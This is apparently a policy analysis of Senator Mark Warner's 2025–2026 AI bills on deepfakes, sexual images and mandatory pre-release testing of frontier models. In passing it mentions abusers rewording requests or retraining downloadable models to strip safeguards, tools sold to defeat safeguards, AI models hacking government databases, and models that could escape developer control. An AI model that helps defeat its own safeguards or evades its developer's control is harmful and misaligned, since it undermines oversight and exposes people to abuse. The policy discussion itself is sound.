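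Requiring labels may be legally safer than a ban, since the Supreme Court has often upheld disclosure rules for political ads. Warner also has a longer record on disclosure. In 2017 he and Klobuchar introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended disclosure rules to online political ads. In 2024 Fischer cited that bill's failure when she blocked a second Klobuchar bill, on labeling AI in campaign ads. In June 2026 Warner joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, in introducing the AI Labeling Act. It would require a visible label and a machine-readable one on AI-generated images, video and audio, whatever their subject. The labels would help voters recognize AI-generated ads from campaigns that obey the law, but would help less against foreign forgers who use software that adds no label.

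In August 2026, Steptoe still listed S. 1213 as only introduced. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that Democrats, if they retook Congress, wanted to require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Democrats won both chambers in November, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026).

### Intimate and abusive images

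Labeling a sexual deepfake as fake does little for the person it depicts. The U.S. Congress recognized in the findings of the DEFIANCE Act that victims suffer even when viewers know the image is false. Congress has therefore gone further on sexual deepfakes than on those involving markets or elections, though Warner did not lead either of the two main measures.

Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sponsored the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, despite warnings from civil-liberties groups that platforms might also take down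 lawful speech. The DEFIANCE Act, from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let victims sue people who knowingly make, distribute or solicit AI-generated intimate images of them without their consent. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but still needed House approval, Fox News noted. The Senate approved both bills by unanimous consent, so Warner has no recorded vote on either.

Warner's own bill, the Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, mainly addresses the models that can produce the images. He introduced it as S. 5057 on July 21, 2026. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, became a cosponsor on August 7, according to PRIA's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

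| | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Publishers of images, and platforms | People who make, distribute or solicit fakes | AI models in federal use, and tools that remove safeguards |
| Help for an adult victim | Removal within 48 hours | Right to sue | No right to sue |
| Lead senator | Cruz | Durbin | Warner |
| Status | Law since May 2025 | Passed the Senate in January 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |

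If a man used an app to turn a photo of a colleague into a nude image and posted it, the Take It Down Act would let prosecutors charge him and would require the platform to remove the image. The DEFIANCE Act would let the colleague sue him. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal agencies might have to stop using the model behind the app.

According to the summary of the bill by Warner's office in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), developers could test a model to show that it is "incapable" of generating child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of adults. NIST's process would identify the "verified" models, and agencies would have to remove all others, including untested ones.

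The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would do less. NIST would start writing performance benchmarks within 90 days of enactment and open a voluntary testing program within 180 days. But the ban on federal purchase and use of a model would apply only after an official found that the model did not comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable later standard, or after a federal court found that it had generated illegal images of children or nonconsensual intimate images of an identifiable adult. Failing a benchmark would not by itself be grounds for a ban, and agencies could keep using an untested model until an official or a court acted. Officials would also have to judge compliance with a voluntary guide that sets no pass mark, the same difficulty as in Warner's 2023 bill.

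Once an official had found a model noncompliant, agencies and their contractors would have 180 days to remove it, though the government could give the vendor a chance to fix it first. If no vendor could make the changes, as with some models that anyone can download, an agency could add its own safeguards and publicly certify that they were sufficient.

No test could show that a model is incapable of producing these images. If testers made 10,000 attempts and all failed, they could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million similar requests could still yield 3,000 images. The calculation also assumes that users make the same requests as testers, but an abuser will keep rewording a request until something works. If the model can be downloaded, the abuser can also retrain it on new images after it has passed the test.

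Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children also raises a legal problem, because US law bans making or possessing them and the bill contains no exception for testers. Testers could check separately whether a model will produce nudity and whether it will produce realistic children, since a model that does both may be able to combine them. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed encouraging developers to find and remove known abuse images from training data, according to Cornyn's office in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). That would remove one source of a model's ability to produce such images, but the model could still combine what it had learned from lawful pictures of children and of naked adults.

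Warner told the Senate that there is "absolutely no legitimate use" for an AI system capable of generating such images. Many general-purpose image models probably have some of that capability, restrained by safeguards. Taken literally, Warner's standard would exclude even models with good safeguards. The bill's benchmarks are more realistic, because NIST could measure how often safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to defeat them. It would have to update the tests as abusers found new methods.

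The bill would also ban people from deliberately making or selling tools designed and promoted to defeat a model's safeguards. Both this ban and the right to sue cover only sexual images of children. People whose likeness appears in such images could choose to recover either their actual losses plus the violator's profits or a fixed $50,000, and a court could triple the award against a repeat violator. Developers could sue the makers of tools that defeated their safeguards.

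The bill also lets victims sue a developer whose safeguards were too weak, but it ties that claim to a violation of the ban on circumvention tools. A developer with poor safeguards has not made such a tool, and no other part of the bill requires developers to have safeguards. Unless Congress rewrites the clause, victims who sue such a developer might have no violation to prove.

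## The 2026 bills to test AI models before release

Warner's 2024 bill relied on companies to voluntarily report problems with their AI systems. In July 2026 he proposed requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to give the government access to the models before release. Incident reports help people avoid repeating a failure, but they come too late if a model can help attackers break into computers as soon as it is released.

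Senator Mark Warner's office justified the change by saying that some new models can find and exploit severe software flaws on their own and faster than people can. The best-known example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations in April, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump still supports Warner's concern, because many organizations are slow to fix flaws that are already public.

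In a July 21 floor speech published by his office, Warner also said that China had made AI a national priority and that Russia, Iran and North Korea wanted it for espionage and cyberattacks. Hostile actors could also steal an American model, so he wanted "a higher standard of security" for the most advanced systems before they were widely deployed. He said Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

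The Trump administration was already intervening without a law written for the purpose. In June, Executive Order 14409 invited developers to submit models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). In an August 4 letter, Warner and four other Democrats criticized the administration's case-by-case approach and its "opaque standards" for judging a model's security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A statute could make testing compulsory and the government's conduct more predictable.

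Warner introduced the testing bill on July 21 as one of six bills, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The others included the SAFE AI Act on sexual images and bills on data centers, worker retraining and doctoral programs. The AI AGENT Act covers AI agents that act for consumers, such as by shopping or booking travel. It would guarantee these agents secure access to certain large online platforms and impose a duty of loyalty to their users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would keep a registry of trusted agents. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

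### The Secure A.I. Development Act

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), a U.S. Senate bill, defines a frontier model by what it can do, regardless of how much computing power its developer used to train it. The definition includes any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A model that excels at finding software flaws could qualify even if its developer built it for defenders, since attackers could use the same skill.

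A definition of this kind should not go out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. But it is hard to apply, because "could be modified" might cover a fairly weak model that someone could retrain for hacking. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop a process for testing which capabilities count. The bill sets no deadline for this and does not delay the developers' duty to provide access. NIST would also have to open a registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment, a month before the board had to hold its first meeting. Developers might therefore have to work out whether the law covered them before the tests existed. They would also have to guess whether an updated version counted as a new model.

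NIST, the secretary of commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member of the board. The secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would have to disclose financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. The board would not approve or reject individual models. Apart from the testing process, its main job would be to write best practices in areas such as cybersecurity, public descriptions of models, and the risk of a developer's staff misusing or stealing a model.

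The NSA would do the testing. At least 21 calendar days before releasing a frontier model, the developer would have to give the agency's AI Security Center access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. Besides sending the model questions as a customer would, the NSA could use the weights to retrain a copy to remove the safeguards and see what an attacker who stole the model would get. This is important because the definition covers what a model could become after modification.

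However, weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a second copy would give thieves a second target. The access clause does not limit how long the NSA could keep the weights or what else it could do with them. The agency spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds software flaws would help with both. Those two jobs can conflict when the government decides whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it secret. Another part of the bill would require agencies to examine whether their existing process for making that decision can handle flaws in AI systems. The director of national intelligence would report on whether attackers' use of AI to find flaws changes the case for disclosure.

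The bill would also revive Warner's 2024 proposal for an NSA test-bed and extend it to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, and to the firms that supply their software. Both groups could use the test-bed to learn how an unreleased model affects their systems. If the model could break into a program that controls electrical substations, for example, the supplier could fix the program before attackers had access to the model.

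Developers would have to enter each frontier model in NIST's registry before release, though they could contest the need to do so. Warner's summary describes the registry as public, but the bill's text refers to "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public", which may mean only that the models are available. Much of the rest of S. 5061 updates the 2024 bill's voluntary incident database and its changes to the public lists of software flaws. The bill also adds a pilot program in which the NSA would share intelligence about foreign theft and sabotage with AI companies that supply the government.

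A developer that failed to give the NSA access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no maximum. The attorney general would first have to notify the developer and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. For example, a company might release a model on June 1 without telling the NSA and receive the notice on July 1. If it ignored the notice, the minimum fine would reach $3.8 million by July 8, but if it complied by then, it would apparently owe nothing for more than a month of sales. This might be reasonable for a company that had misread the definition, but it would also let a careless one wait until it was caught before complying. A developer that had published its weights for download could not comply, because it could not recall the copies.

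The government could not use S. 5061 to block a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, pointed out that a developer would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests, obtain approval or fix what the agency found. The NSA would only share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The firm also found no procedure for disputes over test results and no explanation of how a company would take part in a classified review. To order a stop to a release, the government would need to use another law, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

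The clause on fines conflicts with this voluntary approach. It counts the days on which a model is available "without having obtained" the NSA's guidance, but the NSA has no deadline for issuing any. A developer that gave access a few days late could therefore keep accumulating fines while it waited for the agency. This would affect only developers that had missed the deadline for access, and Congress could fix it by ending the fine on the day the NSA received the model.

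Warner introduced S. 5061 alone, and it had no cosponsors when PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarized it. His 2023 and 2024 bills were less demanding, and each had a Republican partner.

### The September bill

Public alarm about AI grew sharply in September. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Roll Call described news of AI models hacking into government databases as increasingly common, and companies disclosed their own safety incidents. By mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

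On September 24, Warner and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. "It feels like this issue has arrived," Warner told Virginia reporters that day (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers, Roll Call reported. Frontier developers would need to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents, which S. 5061 had left voluntary.

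| | S. 5061 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | July 21, 2026 | September 24, 2026 |
| Sponsors | Warner | Warner and Schatz |
| Who gets access to the model | NSA | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Deadline for access | 21 days before release | 45 days before release |
| Board's role | Develops tests and best practices | Sets enforceable standards and security controls |
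| Safety plans | Not required | Required |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
| Power to block a release | None | None reported |

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1. It would have to give the NSA access by May 11 under S. 5061, and the safety board access by April 17 under the September bill. If the NSA discovered on May 20 that the model could take over the control software of a common type of water pump, the agency could warn the developer and perhaps the software's maker. The developer could still release the model on June 1 without changing anything.

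Under the September bill, testers would have had more than three extra weeks to find the problem, and the pump software's maker would have had more time to fix it. If the board had already set a standard on hacking ability, the developer would also have had to meet it. The effect of that requirement would depend on the standards and on the penalty for breaking them. If the developer learned on June 10 that someone was using the model to attack water plants, it would have to report this by June 13 if the threat to national security was imminent, and otherwise by July 10.

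The longer wait has a drawback, because developers often keep improving a model until shortly before release. Roll Call did not report whether a late change would restart the 45 days. Developers might put off useful fixes if it did, and the board might test a different model from the one the public received if it did not. Neither bill, as described, would require access to a model that a company used only internally, because both deadlines count back from release. Such a model could still be stolen or escape its developer's control.

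### Cruz's objection

On September 24, Warner told reporters he would ask the Senate that afternoon to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but he did not make the request until September 29. He expected it to fail. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so the bill did not pass that day.

According to Roll Call, Cruz shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing patchwork of state AI laws. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China and warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

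The complaint about haste was fair. The bill was five days old and had no number yet, and unanimous consent would have sent it to the House without a committee hearing or a chance for amendments. When he asked for that consent, Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". He said no senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress could do without action, and he argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to other problems, such as jobs and the liability of AI agents. Warner had left those subjects out of the bill, but a new regulator with binding standards is still a large change to make without debate.

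Warner had a better case on the Commerce Department's power than his reported remarks suggest. The department had acted against Anthropic in June under export rules that Congress did not write for this purpose. Published standards would give companies something to rely on and could restrain both officials and developers. Cruz's idea of using judges has merit for disputes over a particular release, since a company could contest the government's evidence before someone independent. Judges are less suited to writing technical standards, so a bill could create a safety board and still let companies appeal to a court.

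The conflict with state laws may be manageable. California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Warner's bill could add a third deadline for the same incident. Congress could let developers file one report for all three governments without overriding the states' other requirements, such as published safety frameworks.

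Cruz and Warner drew opposite conclusions from competition with China. If regulation delays American developers, Chinese ones may catch up, which is a reason to keep any waiting period short. Warner worried that China could also catch up by stealing a poorly protected model. A 45-day wait would delay each release, but the theft of a model's weights could give away years of work. Testing would help prevent theft only if the government also examined how the developer guards its weights. The September bill's security controls could cover this, while S. 5061 would leave such measures to voluntary best practices.

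### The White House accord and the rival talks

On the day of Warner's request, President Trump met at the White House with the heads of AI and technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives, under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Roll Call reported that it listed specific steps for companies and left open turning them into law "over time". Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why the public should trust the industry to regulate itself.

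The companies could start on those steps without waiting for Congress. But a voluntary accord works only as long as each company finds it worth keeping. Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. A developer that delays a release to fix a problem may lose customers to one that does not, so even a well-meaning company has reason to want a rule that binds its rivals.

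Thom Tillis, Warner's Republican partner on the 2024 bill, was more open to self-regulation. He suggested that the industry work out rules to operate under, perhaps with some form of certification. Hawley was closer to Warner, and in an op-ed published the same day he called on national security grounds for mandatory testing of models before release.

Cruz was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

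The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators were therefore considering a measure that was stronger in one respect than S. 5061. If this was the draft Cruz was working on, he and Warner disagreed less about whether government should have power over releases than about who should check that power and what should happen to state laws.

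*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee could now consider a bill only in the session between the November election and the new Congress. Schatz also wanted to use that session, or to return sooner if AI caused a catastrophe. In an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), he argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened. On October 1, Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

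### After the November election

Warner won a fourth term on November 3, defeating the Republican Bert Mizusawa, according to unofficial results in Potomac Local News' *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa* (2026). He has said that this term will be his last (Pope, *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*, 2026). Both of his testing bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

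Democrats will control the Senate from January. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee and is in line to chair it again, and a Democrat will probably replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. But Warner would still need Republican votes to reach 60.

Warner could use the Intelligence Committee to attach testing requirements to the annual intelligence bill, which is how part of his 2024 proposal became law. S. 5061 is better suited to this approach than the September bill because it would have the NSA do the testing, and his committee oversees the NSA. The September bill is stronger, but it would give the testing to the Commerce Department, so he would probably need the Commerce Committee's cooperation.
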